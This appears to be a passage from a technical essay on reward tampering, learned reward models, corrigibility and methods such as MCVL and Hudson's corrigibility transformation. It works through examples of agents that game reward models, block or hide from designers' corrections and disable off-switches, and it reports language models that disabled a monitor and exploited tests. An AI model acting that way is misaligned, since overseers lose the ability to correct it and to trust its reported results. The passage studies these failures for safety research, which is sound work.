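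The split is only a convenient way to divide the reward, though, and the incentive it reveals is easy to overinterpret. One could just as well split the exact reward into what the agent earns on odd-numbered steps and what it earns on even-numbered steps. The formal test would find an instrumental goal on each part, but nobody would say the agent has a special interest in odd-numbered steps.

### What follows about the agent's aims

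Three claims are easy to confuse: that the agent ends up in overestimated states, that it goes there because they score highly, and that it seeks errors for their own sake.

The agent need not end up in overestimated states. If the model assigns a delivered diamond a reward of −3 instead of 1, the agent leaves the diamond outside. It loses the full 15 while visiting only states whose reward the model estimates correctly, because the errors that change its choice are underestimates on the route it avoids. But if the errors on the best plan don't add up to a negative number, the inequality above guarantees that any worse plan the agent chooses passes through overestimated states. This condition probably holds in most cases, since training data usually cover ordinary work much better than anything else.

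An agent seeks an overestimated state because of the error only if it would have chosen differently without the error. If the reward model overestimates a delivered diamond by scoring it 1.2, the agent may still have delivered the diamond under the correct score, as it would in this example. When the agent chooses a plan that is worse than another by the exact reward function, the errors are the reason, because without them the best plan would have scored higher. This argument assumes that the agent compares plans by their scores. For a trained policy that doesn't, showing that errors caused the choice requires evidence about what training rewarded.

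An agent with a frozen reward model does not seek errors as such. It scores a state by R̂(s) alone, regardless of how much of that value is true reward and how much is error. It is indifferent between a state worth 1 that the model scores correctly and a state worth 0 that the model overrates by 1, whereas an agent that sought errors would prefer the second. Giving the agent a list of all the misjudged states would not change its plan.

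An agent that seeks only high scores can behave much like one that seeks errors. Suppose no state is really worth more than 1. Any state the reward model scores above 1 is then overestimated, and the agent prefers it to every state the model scores correctly.

### Tampering or gaming

Everitt and Hutter define tampering by its effect, the failure of the conditions under which the reward process was meant to work. In the 2021 version of their gridworld, the reward function wrongly rewards rocks until the agent visits the user's tile, and even walking around the user counts as tampering. The definition does not depend on the agent's reasons, so an agent that steps on the switch because its model overrates that square is still tampering.

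Yet the same paper classes it as gaming when an agent collects unintended reward by visiting states to which the reward function wrongly assigns a high value. Both labels fit because the agent games the reward model, which was flawed from the start, and in doing so tampers with the reward program by doubling its θ. The agent's behaviour can look exactly like that of a standard agent that wants θ doubled, although it has no instrumental goal concerning θ.

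If the designers use the reward model as the implemented reward function, and the switch does not affect it, the agent is only gaming the reward function. An ordinary Markov decision process doesn't separate the reward function from the rest of the world, so the same behavior can be labeled differently depending on the designers' interpretation.

The difference affects one of the paper's larger claims, that its design principles remain robust against reward tampering however capable the agent becomes. If the claim is only about instrumental goals to change the reward function, it still holds for a frozen model that doesn't take the reward parameters as input, but it doesn't hold for tampering as the paper defines it, because a more capable agent can find and reach more overestimated states, and some of them may involve the switch.

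One of Everitt and Hutter's proposals for preventing input tampering is to calculate rewards from the agent's belief state, its internal summary of what it has observed. They concede that the agent may then game the reward function by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. They add that if an agent has no motive to alter its own predictive model, the relationship between the world and its beliefs stays stable, so the beliefs are interpretable in principle. They also write in their conclusions that their principles leave open the problem of specifying a good reward function. That problem includes cases where the agent has only a learned approximation of a good function.

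### The optimizer's curse

Selection alone can produce overestimates, even when the errors are as often negative as positive. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three is on average 0.85 too high.

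The overestimate grows with the number of options. For a thousand equally good plans it averages 3.2 standard deviations, for a million about 4.9, and for a billion about 6.1.

The curse describes disappointment, which can occur without loss. If all the plans are equally good, the agent loses nothing by choosing the most overrated one. When the plans differ in quality, choosing the highest estimate favors better plans as well as overrated ones. Suppose the exact returns of a million plans are, like the errors, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The winning plan then scores about 6.9 above the average plan, half of it reward and half error. The agent gains 3.4 over a random plan and loses 1.4 compared with the best one. The overestimate is smaller than when the plans are equally good. In Smith and Winkler (2007), a correction to the paper, the expected disappointment also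 shrinks as the true values move further apart.

For tampering, the important comparison is between two groups of plans. Suppose there are a million plans that avoid the switch, each with an exact return of 15, and a million that cross it, each with an exact return of 13. If the errors in the plans' scores have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the best scores in the two groups are on average about

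15 + 4.9σ₁ and 13 + 4.9σ₂.

If the errors have the same spread, the difference of 2 remains, and the agent usually avoids the switch unless the errors are large. But once σ₂ exceeds σ₁ by more than about 0.41, the best plan over the switch tends to have the higher estimate. With σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 1.5, for example, the best estimate averages 19.9 for plans that avoid the switch and 20.3 for plans over it. So even if the model is not biased towards tampering, maximization favours the group whose rewards it estimates less reliably. States after tampering are likely to belong to that group because the training data rarely include them.

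This calculation assumes that errors are independent. Plans that pass through the same states share the same errors, so a million plans that all end with the same delivered diamond may have only a few independent chances to be overrated. The number of independent chances is closer to the number of separately misjudged states than to the number of plans.

Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, published a year later, overlaps a good deal with their article and also uses a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, according to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). Such an analysis pulls each estimate towards what is typical for options of its kind. When reward and error have the same spread, it halves every plan's distance from the average. This removes the expected disappointment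 but leaves the plans in the same order, so the agent makes the same choice. To change the choice, the correction has to shrink less reliable estimates more than reliable ones, which requires knowing which are less reliable.

### Turner's argument against optimizing evaluations

Abram Demski's post *Stable Pointers to Value* (2017) explains the idea behind current-RF optimization using a box that calculates utility. The agent uses the box to evaluate imagined futures instead of trying to get high numbers out of it later.

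Demski adds that such an agent can be uncertain about the right utility function, as Daniel Dewey showed. In the switch example, suppose the agent gives probability q to a function that rewards standing on the switch with 1, and the remaining probability to one that rewards it with 0. Standing there scores 19q, which exceeds 15 only if q is above 0.79. Uncertainty can therefore prevent the agent from basing its plan on a mistaken idea. But the averaged function is still a function of the state, and it also overestimates some states.

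In 2022, Alex Turner argued that an agent can fail by optimizing the output of such a box even when it uses the box directly to evaluate futures. In the design he considers, an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. His argument is roughly this.

1. The actor aims to find the plan with the highest grade. It cares about diamonds only to the extent that plans for making diamonds get high grades.
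2. There are so many possible plans that any grader people could realistically train will give some bad plans higher grades than any good one.
3. A capable actor searching for the highest grade will find those plans. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that withstands an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even for a grader somewhat smarter than the actor.
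4. Improving the grader or adding more graders doesn't help enough, because the actor continues to search for whatever mistakes remain.
5. Agents can plan without working this way, so designers should give up the whole pattern.

To support the last step, Turner compares two children. One wants his mother to judge that he is working hard, and the other wants to work hard. Both may evaluate plans before they act, but only the first has a reason to look for plans that would fool his mother.

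The first premise only partly describes a current-RF agent. Such an agent chooses plans by calculating their grades, rather than by representing the grader in its world model and aiming to make that grader produce high numbers. It would give a plan no credit for altering the reward model, since the current model also scores the future in which the alteration has happened. But the second and third premises require only an agent that picks the highest-scoring plan, so they apply fully to a current-RF agent.

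However, they apply to fewer plans. Turner's grader may have to judge a plan from its description, which a clever actor could make misleading. The reward model scores predicted states, so a bad plan can win only if it leads to states that the model scores too highly, or if the agent wrongly predicts that it leads to good ones. Whether such a plan exists depends on the errors. In the original example, with exact predictions and a uniform error below 0.05, no plan that goes over the switch can beat the direct route, so the second premise is false. The premise is much more plausible in a large world with a learned model, but Turner's percentages are personal judgments.

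He also allows an exception for a grader that gives 1 to one exactly specified plan and 0 to all others, because such a grader leaves the agent nothing to exploit. But designers who can write down that plan have little need for an agent to find it.

Critics replied that a grader only has to be good enough that the actor can't exploit its errors. It could also examine the reasoning behind a plan, not just the plan itself. Their more fundamental objection was to the fifth premise. Someone has to instil the love of hard work in the second child, and may get it slightly wrong. The child might come to value difficult work for its own sake, and enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Likewise, if trainers mistakenly reward an agent for pictures of diamonds, it might come to value the pictures. If it pursues them competently, the outcome may be no better than if it had fooled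 a grader.

Turner answered that imperfect values are less fragile than imperfect graders, because an agent that cares about diamonds does not want to find inputs that trick it into seeing diamonds. Such an input could still fool the agent. In an example from the discussion, a child who wants to work hard reads about neurosurgery, badly overestimates how safely a friend could operate on his brain, and asks for the operation. Turner accepted that this could happen but distinguished it from deliberately searching for such mistakes.

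A defender of Turner's view added that instilling values requires only one thing to go right, while a grader design requires both an actor that pursues the intended grades and a grader that withstands everything the actor can devise. An opponent replied that the difficulties of the two designs come from the same source, since people who can't evaluate a system's plans accurately will also struggle to instil the right values. They agreed that neither design was obviously better, though the defender still found values more promising.

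For a current-RF agent, much of this dispute is about what to call the reward model. It can be described as a grader whose mistakes the agent exploits, or as the agent's own goal, which is wrong only relative to the function the designers wanted to approximate. Either way, the agent stands on the switch, because doing so scores 19 rather than 15. To prevent this, designers would have to change how the agent searches or make its score reflect how reliable the reward model is.

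### Underestimates, limited search and helpful errors

The model can also underestimate the reward from tampering, which makes tampering less likely. But underestimates don't cancel out overestimates when the agent has many ways to tamper, because it needs only one that is sufficiently overrated. Suppose there are 100 independent ways to tamper, and each has a 1% chance of being overrated enough to beat the direct route. The chance that at least one beats it is 63%. With 500 ways, the chance is over 99%, however badly the model underrates the rest. Underestimates therefore protect against tampering only if the model systematically underrates it.

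Real agents also don't compare all possible plans. Comparing fewer plans reduces the overestimate, but only slowly. Going from a million random plans to a thousand lowers it from 4.9 standard deviations to 3.2. How the agent generates its plans can matter far more than how many it compares. Suppose a plan has 10,000 details that don't affect the exact return, and the model wrongly adds or subtracts 0.01 for each. For random plans, the total error has a standard deviation of 1, so the best of a million is overrated by about 4.9. A planner that adjusts each detail to raise the score reaches an error of 100, so an agent that considers only three plans is no safer if such a planner proposed them.

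If an agent finds the highest-scoring plan, an error is harmless as long as the best plan still scores highest. The model can underrate any other plan by any amount, or overrate it by less than the gap between its true value and the best plan's. For example, overrating the switch by less than 0.79 doesn't change the agent's choice.

Policy-gradient agents have a different boundary between harmful and harmless errors. Shang and colleagues show that an output generally does not become more likely if its learned reward is below the initial policy's average. An error that keeps the reward below that average is therefore usually harmless, unless the output is actually the best one. An error that raises a poor output above the average can slow learning, even if another output still scores higher.

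The same paper proves that some errors help. Policy gradient can get stuck for an arbitrarily long time on mediocre outputs that were more probable at the start than the best one, and a reward model that underrates them can speed up learning. In the switch example, this can happen if an untrained policy does nothing 90% of the time, takes the detour 9% of the time and takes the direct route 1% of the time. In the simplest version of the paper's setting, an output's tendency to be chosen grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage over the average. With exact rewards, the average return is 1.32, so the rate is 0.09 × 11.68, or about 1.05, for the detour and 0.01 × 13.68, or about 0.14, for the direct route. The policy therefore drifts towards the switch at first. If the model wrongly scores the detour at 0, only the direct route's tendency to be chosen grows.

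A planner doesn't need this kind of help because it finds the direct route at once. But an error can also keep a planner from tampering. In the layout where the route over the switch is quicker and lets the diamond earn for 16 steps, an agent with exact reward queries crosses the switch. If the lever then stays down for 19 steps and the model subtracts 0.06 from the reward at each of them, the quicker route scores 14.86 instead of 16. The direct route still scores 15, so the agent with the inaccurate model avoids the switch.

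## Whether the agent protects its reward model's errors from correction

Designers who discover that their reward model overrates the switch will want to replace it. A current-RF agent scores that replacement with the model it has now. If it foresees that the corrected model would change its later behaviour, it may have a reason to prevent the correction. (Calculations that the text does not credit to a source are again derivations added here.)

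### What a TI-considering agent preserves

Claim 2 of Everitt and Hutter states that a TI-considering agent's later reward function matters to the agent only because it will determine the agent's later actions. The agent evaluates those actions with its present reward function, so the only instrumental goal it may have for its reward function is to preserve it.

The agent can change its reward function and still count as preserving it here, as long as every later policy that is optimal under the new function is also optimal under the old one. Doubling all rewards meets this condition, and so does lowering the reward for a delivered diamond from an overestimated 1.2 to the correct 1, because the direct route stays best. The agent has no reason to resist corrections like these, which leave its behaviour unchanged.

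A TI-considering agent has reason to preserve its current reward function whether or not that function is correct. In the 2021 gridworld, visiting the user would correct the initial reward for rocks, so the agent avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If the reward function is a learned model, the agent preserves the whole model, including its errors.

### How much a correction costs the agent

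Suppose the present model and the corrected one differ by at most ε in every state, and H steps remain after the correction. Let Ĵ be a plan's score under the present model and J′ its score under the corrected one, and let π̂ and π′ be the plans that the two models rank highest. Then

Ĵ(π′) ≥ J′(π′) − Hε,

J′(π′) ≥ J′(π̂),

J′(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − Hε.

The outer lines hold because the two scores of any plan differ by at most Hε, and the middle line holds because π′ is best under the corrected model. Together these lines give Ĵ(π′) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − 2Hε, so accepting the correction lowers the agent's own score by at most 2Hε. This is the earlier bound on loss with the two functions exchanged, and Tětek and colleagues prove the discounted version in the same way.

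The bound concerns the size of the change, whether or not the change is an improvement. A TI-considering agent therefore protects errors in θ from correction for the same reason that it protects θ from an accidental change of sign.

Suppose the reward model is exact except that it gives a reward of 1 for standing on the switch, and the agent learns before it moves that the designers are about to correct this. If the agent accepts the correction, it will take the direct route, which the present model scores at 15. If it blocks the correction, it can stand on the switch and score 19. Accepting therefore lowers the agent's score under the present model by 4, although the correction is worth 15 to the designers.

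The designers' gain plus the agent's loss equals the summed errors along π̂ minus those along π′, here 19 − 0. This total can't exceed 2Hε, so for a given ε, the more the designers gain from a correction, the less the agent can lose by it.

The agent compares the reward it would lose if corrected with the reward it would give up by resisting. It would use up to three steps to block the correction, since standing on the switch for the remaining 16 steps still scores more than 15. It could also use those steps to hide the problem. If the designers watch only the first four steps and correct the model only if they see the agent on the switch, the agent can arrive at step 5 and score 16. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) lists such behaviour, along with preventing people from sending updates, among the ways an agent may avoid being updated.

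The agent will block even a correction that loses it very little reward, provided that blocking loses it less. With a bonus of 0.12 for each step with the lever down, the detour scores 15.28 and the direct route 15, so a correction loses the agent only 0.28. If blocking the correction would delay the detour by a step, the agent accepts the correction, because the delay would lose it 1.12. But it blocks the correction if doing so takes only one radio message and no time.

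To rule out resistance using the bound alone, designers would have to ensure that every way of resisting carries a penalty greater than 2Hε. With ε = 0.01, that threshold is 0.4 over 20 steps and 40 over 2,000. Alternatively, they can shorten H by correcting late. An agent whose score covers only the current episode loses nothing from a correction that takes effect after the episode ends. This option is unavailable if the agent runs without a fixed end.

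### The agent that does not resist

A TI-ignoring agent doesn't consider an upcoming correction when it plans, so it would head for the switch, receive the correction, and turn back towards the diamond. In the 2021 gridworld, it doesn't avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds as intended. Claim 3 is also less demanding than Claim 2, because it requires only that the reward function be private and state-based.

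The agent protects neither the channel for corrections nor its reward function from accidents. If the cable that carries the designers' updates lies across the quickest route, the agent will break it to save a step. A reward model that slightly overrates a room with a broken cable creates the same problem as one that overrates the lever. The agent then cuts off its own corrections as a side effect, unless breaking the cable loses more reward than the model's errors add.

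Designers may end up with either kind of agent without intending to. Everitt and Hutter cite analyses suggesting that the learning algorithm can determine which kind they get. Some variants of SARSA, which estimates an action's value from what the agent will actually do next, may be naturally TI-considering. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best next action, may be naturally TI-ignoring.

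### What the theorem for rational agents assumes

Everitt and colleagues (2016) state the preservation motive in its most general form and compare three kinds of agent. A "hedonistic" agent scores the future with the utility function it will have then, and they prove that replacing that function with one that always returns 1 is optimal for it. An "ignorant" agent corresponds to the TI-ignoring one, and a "realistic" agent to the TI-considering one.

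The main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal under the initial utility function, in all situations the agent actually reaches. The proof goes step by step. If a successor policy would act worse than the original after some possible observation, choosing it has a lower expected value, because the agent counts the successor's behaviour when it scores the choice. An optimal agent therefore doesn't choose that successor.

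Hibbard's result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) is weaker than the 2016 theorem because it requires that the agent modify itself only when doing so strictly increases value, whereas the theorem holds however the agent breaks ties.

The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a command that sets its utility function to a constant 1. A realistic agent won't use the command, because its successor would win fewer games. The paper judges harmlessness by the initial utility function, which it tacitly assumes matches what the designers want. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the function doesn't match, the agent will resist the designers' attempts to change it. They add that if the utility function is supposed to change as the agent learns, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

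That second warning applies to designers who keep training a reward model while the agent acts, because the agent then has a reason to stop the training. A training rule can have the same effect without any plan by the agent. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a rule that admits new data only if a frozen estimate of the agent's own score does not fall.

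### Which imperfections grow

The 2016 theorem assumes perfect planning. Tětek and colleagues study self-modifying agents with four kinds of imperfection. They measure how much future value the agent has lost by step t, discounting to that step rather than to the start. The table uses a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.01, so an agent can lose at most 10.

| Imperfection | Bound on the loss | Value in this case | Can it grow? |
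|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing plans within ε of the best | min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, 1.7 at step 50, 10 from about step 67 | Yes |
| A utility function wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 | No |
| Predictions that misplace up to ε of the probability | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 | No |
| Discounting the future too steeply | Depends on the two discount factors | – | No |

The growth in the first row comes from discounting, because a loss of δ at step t lowers today's score by only γᵗ⁻¹δ.

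An error in the reward model belongs in the second row. Such errors don't have to be coordinated to cause a loss. In a simple environment where each is +ε or −ε at random, the expected loss is still a quarter of the worst case.

Tětek and colleagues explicitly assume that human operators cannot correct the agent. Under that assumption, a loss that "does not grow" is the best one could hope for. It is less reassuring once designers can offer a correction, because the same stability means the agent has a reason to keep the loss from shrinking.

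When the imperfections are combined, their bounds add, so any planning error makes growth possible again. A TI-considering agent with a learned reward model would probably have both reward errors and planning errors, since backward induction over every possible setting of its parameters is feasible only in small worlds. It could protect its reward errors from correction by the designers and still drift away from its present goals through modifications whose harm looks small at the time.

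### Treating the model as evidence

An agent has a reason to welcome correction if it is uncertain about the intended reward function and believes the user knows more about it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows this in a small game in which a robot can either act at once or let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the robot is uncertain about what the person wants, and the person is somewhat rational, the robot has an incentive to leave the switch working.

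In the switch example, suppose the agent assigns probability 0.9 to the intended reward function giving 1 for standing on the switch, and 0.1 to it giving 0. Going straight to the switch has an expected score of 0.9 × 19 = 17.1. If the agent can ask first and trusts the answer, its expected score is 0.9 × 19 + 0.1 × 15 = 18.6. The answer raises the expected score by 1.5, which is enough to justify using a step to ask. If the agent were certain that the switch deserves a reward of 1, the answer would not raise its expected score at all.

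Everitt and Hutter call this design direct learning (Claim 4). The agent uses the user's data only as evidence about the intended reward function. In the 2021 gridworld, such an agent visits the user as soon as possible, provided it knows that the user's update is trustworthy.

A direct learner has to work out, for every future it simulates, what it would have learned along the way. Everitt and Hutter warn that it is tempting to have the agent instead infer a best guess of the intended function from the data so far and score its plans with that guess. This shortcut produces a TI-ignoring agent, which in the example would give the switch 0.9 per step, score it at 17.1, and see no benefit in asking. Fitting a reward model and then planning with it is the same shortcut, so an ordinary reward model doesn't give the agent this motive to seek correction.

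### When the assumptions about feedback are wrong

The direct learner must also know how reliable the user is. Suppose the user in fact always answers correctly, but the designers have told the agent that users are right only 60% of the time. The user says that standing on the switch is worthless. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is worth 1 falls only from 0.9 to

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.86.

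The switch still scores 16.3, so the agent ignores an accurate correction. It would obey only if it believed users to be right more than about 71% of the time. Within the agent's model, experience can't correct its estimate of how often users are right, because the agent never observes the intended rewards and so can't check users' answers against them.

A more basic failure occurs when the error lies outside what the agent is uncertain about. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a risky action gives a reward of 2 − 52θ and a safe one gives 1. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. With probability 0.1, a programming mistake has reversed a sign, so the agent calculates the risky action's reward as 2 + 52θ. This is either 2 or 54, both greater than 1, so the faulty agent takes the risky action whatever it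 believes about θ and whatever the human advises.

When θ is 1, this loses 50. The combination occurs in 5% of games and lowers the expected result by 2.5, while no game yields more than 2, so no human strategy can achieve a positive average. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty agent ignores it. The same problem arises with reward models when every candidate function overrates the switch. Uncertainty about which candidate is right then gives the agent no reason to listen to someone who says they are all wrong.

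Carey also tries forcing the agent to obey the shutdown instruction and giving it the reward it would have expected from continuing. The agent then lets the human shut it down if avoiding the place where the button works would lower its reward even slightly, but it avoids that place if doing so would raise its reward even slightly, for instance because the button's parts are useful for something else.

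Later work has stated more exactly when an uncertain agent will defer to a human. The conditions Carey and Everitt give in *Human Control* (2023) include that the human never requests shutdown when continuing would be better, and that the agent knows what the human has observed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that the robot never disables its switch if the human is fully rational, but that if the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. People who label data for reward models are not fully rational, and with them uncertainty may not be enough to keep the robot from disabling its switch.

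### Asking what a harmless agent would have been told

With counterfactual reward functions, the designers don't have to specify how reliable the user is. They choose a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. The agent predicts which reward function it would have received had it followed that policy, and optimises that function in the real world. According to Claim 5, under the three assumptions, the agent's only instrumental goal for the implemented reward function is to make it more informative about this hypothetical one. The agent can learn to make this prediction from experience, provided the process that produces updates works the same way in the real and hypothetical cases.

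Everitt and Hutter note that such an agent may ignore a real update that wouldn't have occurred under the harmless policy. This is a serious gap for reward-model errors, because the designers may not discover that the model overrates the switch until they see the agent standing on it. Under the harmless policy, the agent wouldn't have gone near the switch and the designers wouldn't have corrected the model, so the agent disregards the correction.

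They suggest combining the designs so that the agent learns about the intended function as a direct or counterfactual learner does, but ignores the effects of changes to the learning process, as a TI-ignoring agent does. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no motive to prevent the replacement.

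### Making refusal free

Hudson's method has the agent choose, with each action, whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives through an approved channel. Refusing takes no effort, so the agent has no reason to put effort into preventing updates by other means. The designers reward each action with the long-term value it would have under the original goal if the agent refused updates, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts them. The agent chooses each action for this reward alone, so it acts as it would have anyway but accepts the update. The method doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about its goal or to care what the user wants.

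Hudson proves that transforming the goal in this way works for nearly any goal, without reducing performance before an update. In a gridworld with a shutdown tile, it usually produced the intended behaviour, while the alternatives almost never did. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to do so. When the models knew that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases, but this fell to 1% when the prompt described the transformed goal. They still exploited the tests in 92% of cases, because accepting correction doesn't improve the goal before the correction arrives.

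The proof uses exact values, but in practice a network has to estimate them. An error in an action's estimated value adds the same amount whether the agent accepts or refuses, so accepting still leads by δ. But errors can make a detour to disable the update channel look better than the direct route. If each estimate is within e of the true value, the agent is sure to avoid the detour only if the detour's true value is more than 2e below the direct route's. Hudson likewise notes that the method doesn't discourage ways of blocking updates that leave the agent's reward unchanged, and advises designers to make every such disruption reduce the reward at least slightly.

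## Experiments with learned reward models in place of exact queries

The limits derived so far describe the worst that a reward model's errors could do. Finding out what trained models actually do takes an agent that is meant to keep to its current reward function but has only a learned version of it. Opryshko and colleagues built such agents, using the training rule mentioned above. They write that none of the earlier work on the idea evaluated it in practice, which is a little hard on the 2019 gridworld test but true of agents that have to learn the reward. (Calculations that the text does not credit to a source are again derivations added here.)

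### Checking experience before learning from it

These agents learn from transitions, each of which records the state, action, reward and next state for one step. The agent stores transitions in a memory called a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it to improve its value function Q, an estimate of the total future reward after each action.

Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) checks each new transition before it enters the buffer, to keep out rewards that would lead the agent back to an exploit. The agent also trains a reward model R̂ on the rewards it has received.

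1. It compares the reward it received with the reward model's prediction. If the difference is below a threshold, it stores the transition without further checks.
2. Otherwise it copies its networks twice and trains both copies for the same number of updates, one with the new transition and one without.
3. It simulates the policy of each copy from the same starting states and scores both with the reward model and value function it has now:

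   score = (sum over the first n steps of γᵗ × R̂(sₜ, aₜ)) + γⁿ × Q(sₙ, aₙ).

4. It stores the transition if the copy trained with it scores at least as high as the other. If not, it discards the transition and restarts the episode.

With the default gridworld settings, each copy trains for 5,000 updates, and the agent simulates it 20 times, for 30 steps each. This long training is essential. When the researchers compared the policy before and after a single update, the check did not reliably prevent exploitation, because behaviour changes only after the value function has begun to rate the exploit higher, and by then the scorer does too.

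MCVL applies the current-RF idea to training data instead of plans. The agent checks whether learning from an experience would make it behave worse according to its current reward model. Because this check considers how the agent's later behaviour would change, an MCVL agent resembles a TI-considering agent. But the reward model stays fixed only during each check, and between checks it keeps learning from the agent's stored experiences.

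In the switch example, suppose the agent has learned the direct route in a version without the switch. In the full version, it crosses the switch by accident and then delivers the diamond. The step onto the switch gives a reward of 0, as predicted, so the agent stores that transition without checking it. The first reward for the delivered diamond is 2, but the model predicts 1, which triggers the check. The copy trained without this transition takes the direct route and scores 15 over the whole episode, without discounting. If the copy trained with it learns to take the detour, that copy scores 13, and the agent discards the transition.

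Tampering passes the check when it doesn't lower the agent's score. In the layout where the route over the switch is quicker, the copy that takes it scores 16, so the agent stores the doubled reward. The reward model then trains on that reward and starts to assign value to the lowered lever, and the agent uses this model to judge its behaviour in later comparisons.

Small increases can also go undetected, because the agent checks only surprising rewards. The gridworld threshold is 0.05, so a switch that raised the diamond's reward by 4% would never trigger a check, and the reward model would learn the increase. In an episode of 200 steps, the detour would then score 193 × 1.04 = 200.7, compared with 195 for the direct route. Opryshko and colleagues state the requirement that any exploit must raise the reward above the prediction by more than the threshold. They also note that designers can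 set the threshold to zero, though this requires more computation.

### What the agent is guaranteed to reject

Proposition 3.2 in the paper, which has three parts, assumes that each copy's score is within ε of its true return under the intended reward function. Here ε bounds the error in a whole score, not in a single state.

- Safety: if learning from the transition would lower the true return by more than 2ε, the agent rejects it.
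- Permissiveness: the agent never rejects a transition that would raise the true return by more than 2ε.
- Bounded degradation: if the agent accepts a transition, the true return of the copy trained with it is at most 2ε below that of the other copy.

The proof uses the same subtraction as the earlier calculation of the loss from tampering, but with one score ε too high and the other ε too low. Bounded degradation restates the safety claim in reverse, so the proposition gives two distinct guarantees. Each applies to a single transition. A training run stores thousands of transitions, and the reward model changes between them, so the proposition does not rule out small losses adding up.

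Lemma A.1 then limits ε through the errors of the two networks. Let ε_R be the largest error of the reward model over all states and actions, and ε_Q the largest error of the value function. If the simulation is exact and the agent runs it often enough to remove chance, then

ε ≤ (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × ε_R + γⁿ × ε_Q.

The gridworld experiments use γ = 0.95 and n = 30. Since 0.95³⁰ is about 0.21, the agent is certain to reject a transition only if learning from it would lower the true return by more than

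2(15.7 ε_R + 0.21 ε_Q).

Rewards in these tasks lie between −1 and 1, so returns lie between −20 and 20. With ε_R = 0.05 and ε_Q = 1, the margin is 2.0, or 5% of the range of returns. But if the reward model is wrong by 1 in a single state, the margin exceeds 31, and the guarantee covers almost nothing. For the two robot tasks with 1,000 scoring steps and γ = 0.99, the margin is about 200 ε_R.

Designers can't calculate this margin for a real task. ε_R is the reward model's maximum error over all states, including those missing from the training data, and that error is relative to the intended reward, which nobody observes. A reward model that fits every observed reward perfectly can still have a large ε_R if observed and intended rewards differ. ε_Q has a similar problem because it compares the value function with the true values of the copy's policy, on which the value function was not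 trained.

Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that ε is not guaranteed to be small, but argue that the real margin is probably smaller than 2ε. The agent scores both copies with the same networks from the same starting states, so many errors cancel. Errors canceled in the switch example when the lever was hidden and both routes ended in the same state. But an exploit usually leads to states that the other policy never visits, and errors about those states don't cancel.

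### Seven tasks with a planted exploit

The researchers tested MCVL in four gridworlds and in three robot tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each task has an intended goal, which the researchers could measure but the agent could not, and an exploit that gives extra reward.

| Task | Intended goal | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upward | A cell pays +5, but pressing it repeatedly moves the box down |
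| Absent Supervisor | Reach the goal without crossing a punishment cell | The observed penalty depends on a supervisor, who is absent half the time |
| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Bring diamonds, not rocks, to the goal area | A switch changes the reward for rocks from −1 to +10 |
| Reacher | Move the tip of a robot arm to a target | Holding the tip in a hidden region for 15 steps pays +50 |
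| Ant | Make a legged robot run forward | Hard impacts at speed trigger a faulty sensor and a large bonus |
| HalfCheetah | Make a two-dimensional robot run forward | Running fast with the front tip low triggers a bonus |

All agents first trained on data with few or no exploits. For the gridworlds, this data came from a safe version of each task with the exploit removed. For the robots, it came from random movements, which rarely trigger the exploit. The researchers compared MCVL with the same learner without the check, with an "oracle" that learned from the intended rewards, and with a policy that stopped learning after the initial training. They ran each method 10 times with different random seeds.

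Without the check, the learners exploited the flaws. MCVL ended up performing about as well as the oracle in all seven tasks. The policy that stopped learning did much worse in the robot tasks, so MCVL's success there did not come from just keeping its early behaviour. In a version of Box Moving where collecting the +5 does not interfere with moving the box up, MCVL stored every transition and learned the best policy, as the permissiveness guarantee would suggest.

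MCVL's success depended largely on its initial data. In Box Moving, MCVL without any initial data behaved like the unprotected learner. After 100 steps of training in a safe version of the environment, with the exploit removed, some runs avoided the exploit, and after 300 steps all of them did. But to build a safe version, designers have to know the exploit and be able to remove it. The robot tasks avoid this requirement only because the researchers made the exploits hard to find by chance.

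A cruder filter that discarded every transition whose reward differed much from the prediction failed to reach the best performance in Box Moving, because it also discarded surprising but useful transitions. Replacing the rewards of rejected transitions with large penalties worked less well than discarding them. The penalties taught the copies to avoid the exploit too, so the two copies behaved alike and the check had less to detect.

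### A frozen reward model without the check

Most of MCVL's components exist because its reward model keeps learning. To find out what the check contributes, Opryshko and colleagues also trained agents without it. They froze the reward model after the initial training and kept training the policy and value function on its predictions instead of the observed rewards. These agents stored every transition.

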